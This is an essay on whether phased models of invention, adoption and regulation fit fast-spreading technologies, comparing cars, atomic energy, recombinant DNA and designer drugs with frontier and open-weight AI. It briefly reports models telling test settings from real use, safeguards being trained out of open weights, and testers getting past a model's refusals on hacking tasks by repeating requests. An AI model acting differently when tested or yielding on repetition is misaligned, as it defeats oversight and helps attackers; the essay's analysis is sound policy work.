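# Do phased models of invention, adoption and regulation fit technologies that spread within months?

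## What is the phased model, and what would make it adequate?

The phased model is the view that a technology passes through invention, adoption and regulation in that order, with time to learn between phases. Someone invents a product or process, people and firms adopt it over years or decades, its harms show as use grows, and a legislature or agency then writes rules against those harms. For example, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, notes that Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

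Anthropologists, economists and sociologists contributed the phases of invention and adoption, and writers on law and policy added regulation as the last phase. No single author proposed the whole sequence. The parts rest on different evidence, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists often credit the early stages of the model to Joseph Schumpeter. *Environmental Policy and Technological Change* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2002) gives the standard version. Invention is the first development of a technically new product or process, innovation is bringing it to market, and diffusion is the gradual spread of a successful innovation as firms and individuals adopt it. Most inventions never reach a market, and a firm can innovate without inventing anything by marketing an old idea that nobody has yet sold.

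Schumpeter's credit for the phased model is doubtful. In *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, Godin (2013) finds a different sequence in Schumpeter's own texts: innovation, then imitation by other firms, then effects on the whole economy. Schumpeter treated invention as a separate intellectual act "without importance to economic analysis", and used the word "diffusion" only once. Godin traces the pairing of invention with diffusion to anthropologists, who had argued since the late nineteenth century over whether distant societies had similar tools and customs because each had invented them or because they had spread from one place. In 1923 Clark Wissler put the two in sequence, with invention first. Economists arrived at similar sequences around 1950, and a version Edwin Mansfield published in 1968 became the convention.

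Some of those anthropologists doubted that the stages were separate. Bronisław Malinowski held that people always rework an invention as they adopt it, so diffusion is itself partly invention. His objection applies with some force to software that users can rewrite.

The American sociologist Everett Rogers focused on the adopters. His *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) followed the individual through awareness, interest, evaluation, trial and adoption. Rogers also divided populations by how early people adopt. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation*, a teaching summary, gives the proportions as 2.5% innovators, 13.5% early adopters, 34% early majority, 34% late majority and 16% laggards. These categories divide a bell curve of adoption dates at fixed distances from the average. Their running total is 2.5%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 100%, which traces a rough S-curve.

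### Why adoption curves are S-shaped

The share of possible users who have adopted a technology usually grows very slowly at first, then quickly, then very slowly again. Jaffe and colleagues cite studies of the mechanical reaper, hybrid corn seed, steel furnaces and industrial robots, which all spread gradually even though they were better than what they replaced. Economists have two main explanations.

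In one account, a new machine is worth a great deal to some users and little to others, and each adopts it when the benefit exceeds the cost. As the machine gets cheaper and better, it becomes worthwhile for more users. If most users are near the middle of the range of benefit, few adopt at first, then many, then few again.

The rival explanation treats adoption like an infection. People learn about a technology from those who already use it, so new adoptions depend on contact between users and non-users. In a village of 100 people, there are 99 possible pairs of a user and a non-user when one person uses the technology, 2,500 when 50 do, and 99 again when 99 do. Adoption is fastest when half the village has adopted, because the number of such pairs is highest then.

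Neither explanation determines how long the S-curve takes. In both, the speed depends on what adoption costs and how much the user gains. A program that costs nothing to try and runs on a phone people already own is worth adopting for a large part of the population on its first day, and news of it spreads through the same phones. Rogers's five groups don't determine the duration either, since they exist by definition whether adoption takes forty years or forty weeks. A regulator who relies on the slow early part of the curve needs that part to last a long time, which the curve's shape doesn't guarantee.

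### How regulation became the last phase

None of these sequences includes law. The sociologist William F. Ogburn came closest among the early writers. He coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay before laws and customs adjust to new machinery. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) documents more than thirty years of his work on the origins, diffusion and effects of technology.

Later writers on regulation treated the delay as a normal stage. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, Margan argues that innovations always precede rules, and that a rule for something nobody has yet invented would be an oxymoron. Margan says this order worked because industrial technologies took years or decades to reach a large market, which gave regulators ample time. It also suited the broader American approach to government, which Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) describe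 in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* as one where markets are the default and regulation corrects their failures afterwards.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a less reassuring account of the same pattern. Environmental regulators are often "stuck in catch-up mode", trying to control products that are already widely used and that companies and customers now have an interest in keeping.

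### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the best-known explanation of why it is hard for regulation to catch up. While a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, observes that Collingridge never set this out as a formal dilemma, and reconstructs it as one in which the regulator must choose from a limited set of options that all have undesirable results. Collingridge called control difficult "and not rarely impossible", which leaves room for late rules that work.

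Late control is difficult because of entrenchment, the way people, firms and infrastructure arrange themselves around a technology. Genus and Stirling recount one of Collingridge's examples, in which electricity planners forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises as forecast, and the planners take this as a reason to build more of the same. Collingridge put little faith in better prediction and instead advised keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct.

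The record since 1980 is better than a strict reading of the dilemma would suggest. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well, mainly because new machines often cause harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists already understand the exhaust from a new engine. Control has been harder where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and weakly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI closely fits the last description and arguably fits all three.

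The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Carvão and colleagues cite two works for the term, a 2007 article by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses and a 2011 volume edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Margan reserves the term for a lag that has become unreasonable, since some lag is ordinary. Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation writing in The Bridge (2018), attributes the problem to cheap computing components that inventors can combine in endless ways, a public that quickly comes to expect new products, and layers of old rules that slow governments down. He says many advocates of innovation see the lag as a "pacing benefit". He largely agrees with them, but accepts that some technologies could do enough harm to need oversight.

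Collingridge's dilemma is easily confused with the pacing problem, but it concerns knowledge and entrenchment and can arise at any speed. Nuclear power was one of Collingridge's own cases. Nuclear plants take years to build, so legislators had plenty of time, yet reversing course was still expensive. The pacing problem is about speed, and it can arise even when the regulator knows what is wrong. Thierer quotes Peter Marks, then an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, on the hundreds of "rogue" clinics selling stem cell treatments. The agency had identified the problem but lacked the staff to pursue all the clinics at once.

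Fast diffusion brings entrenchment forward, because millions of people may depend on a product before an agency has finished studying it. It also brings some of the evidence forward, since a million users find faults sooner than a thousand do. But harms that take years to develop, such as a slow loss of skill or a disease with a long latency, do not appear sooner when more people are exposed.

### Three technologies

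Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, such as generating text, images and audio. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of data, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Most developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access through a website or app, so they can alter or withdraw the model for every user at once. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. Invention therefore no longer ends when the initial training does.

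An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it privately and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a better version later, but nobody can recall the copies already made. Capabilities often appear in closed models before open-weight ones. This delay, called the open-weight lag, matters to regulators because while it lasts, a rule that binds a few companies covers nearly everyone who can supply the capability.

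A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein sequences or genomes, to predict or design biological structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Other tools do the reverse, proposing a sequence for a protein with a desired shape or function. Drug and vaccine developers can use these tools, and so might someone who wants to make a more dangerous toxin or virus. The tools have far fewer users than chatbots, so counting users would understate how far the capability has spread. They produce only designs, so someone still has to obtain the DNA and do the laboratory work, and governments can regulate those steps even when they can't control the software.

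### Description, advice and three tests

People who invoke the phased model may be describing the order in which technologies go through invention, adoption and regulation, or they may be advising regulators to wait for evidence before they act. The description could be true and the advice bad, if rules have always come late and people have always been harmed by the delay. The advice could also be sound for a technology that didn't follow the usual order.

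Regulators have serious reasons to wait. Margan points out that many technologies fizzle out, so making rules for them early would waste effort, and that a regulator who does not yet understand a product may write rules that are too strict or too weak. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. A regulator who waits accepts some harm now in return for a better rule later. Waiting is worthwhile only if the improvement in the rule outweighs both the harm done in the meantime and the added difficulty of changing a technology that people have come to depend on.

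Three questions decide whether the phased model is adequate for a given technology:

1. Do the phases occur in that order?
2. Is there time between them to learn?
3. Can a late rule still change the outcome?

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power plant exhaust. They found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated invention more than public spending on research did. The regulation came after power plants had been invented and adopted, but before much of the inventing of the cleaning equipment, so any claim about the order of the phases has to specify the technology. A reversed order counts against the phased model as a description, but doesn't settle whether it is wise to wait before regulating.

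Whether regulators have time to learn depends on how long a technology takes to go from release to wide use, and how long they need to notice a problem, decide on a measure and bring it into force. Those who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect institutions to adopt it slowly, which would lengthen the first period. But that period is useful only if evidence arrives during it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous capability before release. A regulator could then wait several months and learn little.

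*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes successes of late regulation, but notes that letting pollution grow and cleaning it up afterwards works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. Cars also suited late rules because old ones wear out, so a standard for new cars gradually cleans up the whole fleet. Published model weights do not wear out, though a late rule might still bind the companies that host them or the laboratories that make DNA to order. A late rule's adequacy will therefore often be a matter of degree, depending on how much of the expected harm is still to come when the rule takes effect and how much of that harm the rule can affect.

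## Did earlier technologies follow the sequence?

Most technologies of the past two centuries spread slowly enough for regulators to learn about them as they spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars and the internet. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention. An earlier version with the same title (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

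### How economists measure the lag

No archive holds the date on which Argentina adopted the steamship, so Comin and Hobijn infer such dates from growth in use, in this case the tonnage of the merchant fleet. In their model a technology is a stream of improved versions. A country that has just begun to adopt gains a lot from each additional version, and the gains shrink as versions accumulate, so growth is steep at first and flattens with age. A curve that is still steep indicates a recent start. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report, use the same approach. In simplified notation, the curve is:

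y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D) + ε

Here y is the logarithm of the amount in use in year t, τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag and ε is an error term. β₁ sets the level, β₂ sets the steady growth and β₃ sets how strongly the curve flattens. If β₃ is 1, the logarithmic term adds about 10% a year to growth ten years after adoption and 2% a year after fifty. The estimated lag is the value of D that gives the best fit.

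Comin and Hobijn estimate that steam and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first US steamboat patent dates from 1788. For 394 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology, their method gave an adoption date more than ten years before the technology existed, and Comin and Hobijn dropped those results.

Newer technologies spread faster. A technology invented ten years later had an adoption lag 4.3 years shorter on average, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that gaps in use between countries closed three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. They also found that total use doesn't follow an S-curve when it includes how intensively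 each adopter uses a technology. A regulator who watches only the number of users can therefore miss much of the growth.

Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 119 years for ships, 39 for cars, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Recent technologies did not always spread quickly. Mobile phones and electric cars both date from 1973 in these data, but mobile phones took 14 years and electric cars took 37. The 4G figure overstates how fast the newest technologies spread, because it counts people within reach of a network whether or not they use it, and because it measures from the first commercial service in 2009, whereas the electric car figure measures from a prototype.

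These lags measure the time from a technology's invention to its adoption in a country. They don't measure how long the technology takes to spread from its first customers to most of the population, which is the period a regulator has for learning. The data also don't cover laws, so the order of the phases has to come from individual histories.

| Case | Invention | Wide use | First rules | Effective rules |
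|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor car, US | 1885 | 1920s | 1901 | 1966–68 |
| Atomic energy, US | 1942 | 1970s, for civilian power | 1946 | 1946, for access to materials |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973 | 1980s | 1976 | 1976 |
| Mephedrone (a designer drug), UK | 1929 | 2009–10 | 2010 | 2015–16 |

The last column is partly a matter of judgement, since it depends on what one wanted the rule to do.

### The motor car

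The motor car comes closest to the phased model. Karl Benz built his first car in 1885, and by 1930 Americans had registered about 23 million. Congress didn't authorise federal safety standards for vehicles until 1966.

Rules for drivers came much sooner than rules for car design. Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901. Britain had restricted steam vehicles on its roads since 1865, when Parliament required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of them. Regulation came before nearly all adoption if the 1901 limit counts as its start, but about forty years after wide use if it means rules for how manufacturers design a car.

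Congress moved quickly once it took up car safety. On 30 November 1965, Ralph Nader published a bestselling attack on carmakers' resistance to safety features. A senator introduced a bill the following March, and President Lyndon Johnson signed it in September. Most of the first standards applied to cars built from January 1968. The long delay came before Congress took up the issue, and lack of knowledge explains only part of it, since Ford had offered seat belts as an option on its 1956 models.

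It is hard to say how much the late rule achieved. US road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2014. The rate fell by roughly the same proportion in the 45 years before the law as in the 48 years after it. Part of the later fall came from state laws that required people to wear seat belts, starting with New York's in 1984.

Still, the car was a good candidate for late regulation. Police and coroners counted the dead, so the harm was visible. Hundreds of companies were making American cars at the start of the century, but by 1966 four built nearly all of them, so waiting left regulators with fewer firms to supervise. One crash could kill only a few people, so total deaths stayed roughly in line with the amount of traffic. But many people died during the wait, and US road deaths had passed one million by the early 1950s.

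### Atomic energy

The US government controlled atomic energy before civilians could use it. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, as part of a secret military project. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, before there were any civilian power reactors, and gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. Private companies could not build and run reactors under licence until 1954, and the first full-scale American civilian nuclear power station opened in 1957.

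The 1946 legislation only partly reversed the sequence, because it came before civilian adoption of nuclear technology but after military use. The army had dropped two bombs in August 1945, killing more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and legislators were reacting to a harm that everyone had seen.

Officials could act this early because the government had paid for the invention and owned almost everything connected with it. An atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The useful form of uranium makes up only 0.7% of the natural metal, and separating it took factories that employed tens of thousands of people. Officials could therefore control the technology by guarding a few sites.

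American law could not bind other governments, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the American project. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons some eighty years later, partly because the materials are still hard to make.

The 1946 law determined who could hold nuclear material but left reactor safety for later. The commission wrote safety rules as companies built reactors. It also promoted the industry until Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974. Regulators tightened many requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when utilities were already running about 70 reactors. Reactor safety therefore roughly followed the phased model, although the control of nuclear technology as a whole did not.

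### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA went from invention to national rules in three years. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California invented the technique by joining DNA from different sources and getting bacteria to copy it. Other biologists worried that altered gut bacteria might carry genes from a cancer virus, or resistance to antibiotics, out of the laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

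About 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They agreed that most work could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, issued guidelines on this basis in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and required riskier work to also use strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The first drug made with the technique, human insulin, won US approval in 1982.

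The rules for recombinant DNA research appeared before anyone had seen any harm. They could come this early because few people could do the work, which required enzymes and skills that were scarce in 1974, and most of those people knew one another. NIH didn't need a new law, because it could withdraw grants from a laboratory that ignored the guidelines. Companies had nothing to sell yet, so a pause could not reduce their sales. A few years later, such rules would have been harder to establish. Congress considered bills to bind private firms in 1977 and 1978 and passed none, but firms generally followed the guidelines anyway.

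The pause also gave biologists time to learn, which the phased model expects slow adoption to provide. NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onward as experiments found less danger than people had feared. Since no disaster followed, nobody can tell whether the guidelines prevented one or the risk was always small. The arrangement did not constrain people outside the community that made it. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, and the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret weapons programme that would use the same methods.

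### Designer drugs

Designer drugs are the closest precedent for a technology that spreads within months. Drug laws have traditionally banned molecules one by one, so a chemist can slightly alter a banned molecule to make one that has a similar effect but is legal to sell. *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021) dates the British market in these "legal highs" to the mid-2000s, when young people could buy them online and in "head shops", shops specialising in legal drugs and drug equipment. According to an editorial, *Banning Psychoactive Substances* (2015), about one new substance a week had appeared since the late 2000s.

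Mephedrone, a stimulant, shows how little the date of invention can matter. Chemists first made it in 1929, but it had almost no users until sellers revived it in the 2000s. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) uses a database of drug-related deaths in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, in which toxicologists detected mephedrone in no deaths in 2008, 7 in 2009 and 46 in 2010. The drug took about eighty years to catch on if we count from its invention, as in the economists' data, but two or three if we count from its appearance in the shops.

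The synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis and are often much stronger, show the replacement of one substance by another. These are the numbers of deaths in which toxicologists found four of them, from the data of Rock and colleagues:

| Substance | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5F-ADB | 8 | 37 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
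| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |

A detection means only that the drug was in the body; it may not have caused the death. Most of these substances peaked within a year or two of their first appearance. Each molecule still followed the expected order, with invention and sale before the ban. But each ban gave the trade a reason to invent the next molecule, so for the trade as a whole, regulation came before invention as well as after it.

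### Faster lists and wider definitions

The US Congress tried to deal with unlisted variants in 1986 by passing an analogue law. It lets prosecutors treat a substance as a banned drug if it is meant for human consumption and is substantially similar to a listed drug in both structure and effect. They have to prove this again in each case. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* notes that these trials raise difficult questions of chemistry, and that some synthetic drugs don't meet the criteria at all, for instance because they combine the effects of several classes of drug. The law could therefore apply to a new molecule from the day someone made it, but prosecutors could use it only slowly.

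The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can also list a substance temporarily, as the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) describes. The agency must find an imminent hazard to public safety and give 30 days' notice. The listing then lasts two years and can be extended for a third while the agency works on a permanent one. The agency considers three factors, all about abuse and public risk, rather than the eight required for a permanent listing.

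A decision can take years even when the procedure is short. In 2016 the DEA announced that it would list 7-OH, an opioid-like compound from the kratom plant, as a controlled substance, then withdrew the plan after public comments. It tried again on 1 July 2026. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) put three related compounds under control on 26 August. The order for concentrated 7-OH takes effect on 9 December, ten years after the first announcement, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). One of the three related compounds, however, had no known consumer sales when the DEA gave notice. The agency had found only a website that listed it for future sale, so the rule came before adoption.

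In February 2018 the DEA temporarily listed a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. It defined the class by five ways of modifying the fentanyl molecule, so the order covered potentially thousands of substances, including many that nobody had made. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that police and border officers then came across fewer of the variants that the DEA had not listed individually. Law enforcement officials said that traffickers had less reason to invent new ones, but GAO did not establish what caused the fall.

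Deaths did not fall with the number of fentanyl variants, as ordinary fentanyl was already taking their place. In 2018, US deaths involving fentanyl rose while those involving its variants declined. GAO has since reported more overdose deaths from fentanyl mixed with veterinary tranquilizers such as xylazine, which don't respond to the medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. The class ban is based on fentanyl's chemical structure, so even its very broad definition doesn't cover these tranquilizers. The rise in these deaths doesn't prove that the ban led dealers to add them.

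The ban's breadth hindered science, because some of the thousands of substances it covered may be harmless or medically useful. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study them, but officials and research organisations told GAO that getting all the approvals needed for such strictly controlled drugs can take more than a year. Health officials also doubted that they could complete the scientific review needed for a permanent listing, because so many of the substances were unknown. Congress extended the temporary order several times and made the class ban permanent by statute in July 2025.

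The European Union put more effort into noticing new drugs early. *Synthetic Cathinone and Cannabinoid Designer Drugs Pose a Major Risk* lists the three steps the EU has used since 1997: an early-warning system, a scientific risk assessment and a decision on control. *New Psychoactive Substances* reports that later legislation kept the steps but shortened the deadlines. Through the early-warning system, every member state learns what laboratories elsewhere have found, which helps hospitals even if no ban follows. The system doesn't stop chemists from switching to other new drugs during the assessment.

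Germany added a ban on whole groups of substances in 2016. For *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level* (2022), Kühnl, Aydin and colleagues interviewed 193 users, addiction workers and law enforcement officials. Most welcomed the decision not to punish users but said little had changed for them in practice, although the market had shifted.

### The British blanket ban

Britain also first tried to list substances faster. From November 2011 ministers could ban a substance temporarily while advisers assessed its harms. But ministers still had to name the substance or its chemical family, and sellers kept introducing new ones that the bans didn't cover. In May 2016 Parliament banned the production and supply of any psychoactive substance for human consumption unless the law exempted it.

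The government's own evaluation, the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), found that open sale of the drugs had largely ended. Police identified 332 shops that had stopped selling them, and most British websites had removed them before the law took effect. Use in the general population fell considerably, mainly among people aged 16 to 24.

Part of the trade moved to street dealers, who became the main source, especially for synthetic cannabinoids, and new substances continued to appear. Use in prisons, already common, stayed high or rose. Some homeless and other vulnerable users went back to traditional drugs, though the Home Office had no figures for how many. Deaths related to the new drugs fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. The evaluation concluded that the law had achieved most of its main aims. But the ban applied everywhere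 at once, so there was no region without it for comparison, and enquiries to the national poisons service had begun to fall before it started.

Rock and colleagues are more sceptical, finding that Britain usually controlled drugs before China did, but with limited effect on which drugs appeared in deaths. Detections tended to fall after China, the source of many of the drugs, imposed its own controls. Britain banned mephedrone in April 2010, yet it was detected in 25 to 34 deaths a year from 2011 to 2015. China banned it in October 2015, and the number fell to 7 in 2016. The British blanket ban came in the same period, but it probably explains less of that fall because mephedrone was already illegal in Britain. Detections of synthetic cannabinoids fell from 112 in 2021 to 14 in 2022 after China banned many of their chemical families in May 2021.

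This evidence is based on timing alone. Rock and colleagues did no statistical tests, because the British, Chinese and United Nations controls came too close together. There are also at least two exceptions: British deaths involving four fentanyl variants peaked two years after China controlled them in 2015, and detections of one stimulant dropped sharply three years before China acted.

They also suggest that the 2016 ban sent stimulant users back to cocaine, which is deadlier than some of the drugs it replaced. Their data give this limited support. Cocaine detections rose steeply after the ban, from 597 in 2016 to 1,779 in 2022, but they had already more than doubled between 2010 and 2015. The ban may have added to a rise that was already under way.

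The Home Office and Rock and colleagues can both be largely right. Closing shops deters a curious nineteen-year-old more than a heavy user who already knows a dealer, and heavy users probably account for most of the deaths. The effect of a late rule therefore depends on where it applies. Closing factories eventually empties the market, even years after a drug became popular, because every dose has to be manufactured. This doesn't carry over to a published AI model, which doesn't have to be made again for each new user.

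### Approval before sale in New Zealand

New Zealand tried to control new psychoactive substances before they were sold by reversing the burden of proof. The Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018) explains why ordinary listing had failed. By 2013 there were 200 to 300 unregulated substances, and banning one could take up to two years after experts recommended a ban. Emergency notices, available from 2011, had covered only 22 compounds by July 2013.

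Under the new law, every psychoactive product was illegal until its maker proved that it had no more than a low risk of harm, but some products stayed on sale with interim approval. Some people then protested about the products' safety, and others about testing them on animals. In May 2014 New Zealand's Parliament passed the *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act 2014*, which cancelled all interim approvals. The Act also ruled out animal trials as a basis for approving a product, and no product could pass because there was no accepted alternative.

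By the end of 2018 the regulator had not approved any product, and nobody had applied for a licence to manufacture or sell one. Researchers noticed fewer medical emergencies from synthetic cannabinoids in late 2014, but an illegal market grew. Convictions rose from 7 in 2013 to 172 in 2017, and coroners were investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to these drugs. The New Zealand Ministry of Health concluded that the law had failed to protect health, mainly because of the restriction on animal testing, and had arguably made the risks harder to monitor.

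New Zealand never really tested approval before sale, because the full system could not approve anything and so amounted to a blanket ban. The episode shows how easily an approval requirement can turn into a ban. *Worldwide legislative challenges related to psychoactive drugs* describes how policymakers face serious consequences if they approve a product that proves dangerous, but very few if they keep a harmless one off the market. Before the law takes effect, a regulator in that position needs a test that safe products can realistically pass.

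### Which cases people remember

These four cases are not a representative sample. Teachers and writers use the car because its phases are long and easy to separate, and Asilomar because the meeting has a date, a place and a clear result. Technologies that disappeared before anyone regulated them, or whose harms nobody noticed, are less useful in a lecture. A reader who knows only the famous cases will probably overestimate how clearly the phases separate while they are happening.

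The measured lags have a similar bias. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted and that had records from their early years. This excluded technologies that failed or that governments stopped. They also kept only the 57% of estimates that were plausible and precise. The average lag of 41 years therefore describes successful technologies with good records.

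The designer-drug data are less selective, because toxicologists record rare substances as well as popular ones. Rock and colleagues list 30 named synthetic cannabinoids, 16 of which appear three times or fewer from 2012 to 2022. Bans may have stopped some of these early, and laboratories may have missed others. But the pattern fits Margan's warning that many new technologies fail to catch on. A regulator who wrote a separate rule for every new compound would therefore have spent much of the effort on drugs that hardly anyone took. The regulator would also have had difficulty identifying the dangerous ones in time. In 2020, nothing in the death records distinguished ADB-BUTINACA from compounds that never spread, but a year later it was in 33 deaths.

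## How fast does frontier AI spread, and what exactly is spreading?

The spread of frontier AI is harder to measure than that of a designer drug because "diffusion" covers three processes that run at different speeds. People start using products such as ChatGPT, organisations build those products into their work, and a capability that one company sold under its own controls becomes available without those controls. User numbers matter most to a regulator concerned about what chatbots do to their users, but one concerned about attackers needs to know when a capability becomes available without controls, since a single attacker with a copy may be enough to cause harm.

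### Users and depth of use

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, October 2025). In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products, about 15% of the world's population. Rogers's innovators and early adopters make up 16%, so if the usual S-curve applied, the steepest growth would still be ahead. Yet OpenAI passed a billion users less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, while most of the technologies in Comin and Hobijn's data took decades to reach a typical country at all.

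A weekly user may ask one question or leave several AI agents working all night. One rough measure of how heavily people use AI is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. OpenAI's service for developers was processing half that volume at the end of March. Token counts can mislead, because newer models write out longer reasoning for the same task, and heavier use need not raise an organisation's output in proportion.

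A developer keeps some control over a closed model however many people use it, but loses that control by publishing the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the safeguards remaining in recent open-weight models hardly hindered its testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers overcame these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

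### How Epoch AI measures the open-weight lag

The research group Epoch AI compares open and closed models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Ho and colleagues set out the underlying method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as:

score = σ(α(C − D))

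C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the scores at once makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has an index value of 150.

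In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how many months the best open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind. It counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Since January 2023 open models had trailed by 3.5 months on average, though the true average could plausibly be anywhere between 1.1 and 5.3 (90% confidence interval). Epoch AI rounded the average down to three in its headline. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model.

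Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 with a slightly different method and found an average lag of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and treated the open model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag rose to six months if the open model's central estimate had to be strictly higher.

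The measured lag can depend on the choice of test. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Beijing-based Moonshot AI released in April 2026, has an index value of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 in November 2025, so by the central estimates Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the two models may count as equals under the looser test, which would produce a shorter lag.

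Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 index points in 2026, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. It gave no interval for the four-month estimate. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the three-month estimate's interval includes four months and the two studies cover periods of very different lengths.

### The lag on hacking skills

An average over mathematics, science and programming may be a poor guide to the skills that worry governments. Epoch AI published a separate estimate for hacking in October 2026 and summarises it in *Open-weight models*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

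AISI found a similar lag, four months, by giving models hacking tasks directly. In July 2026 it tested Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

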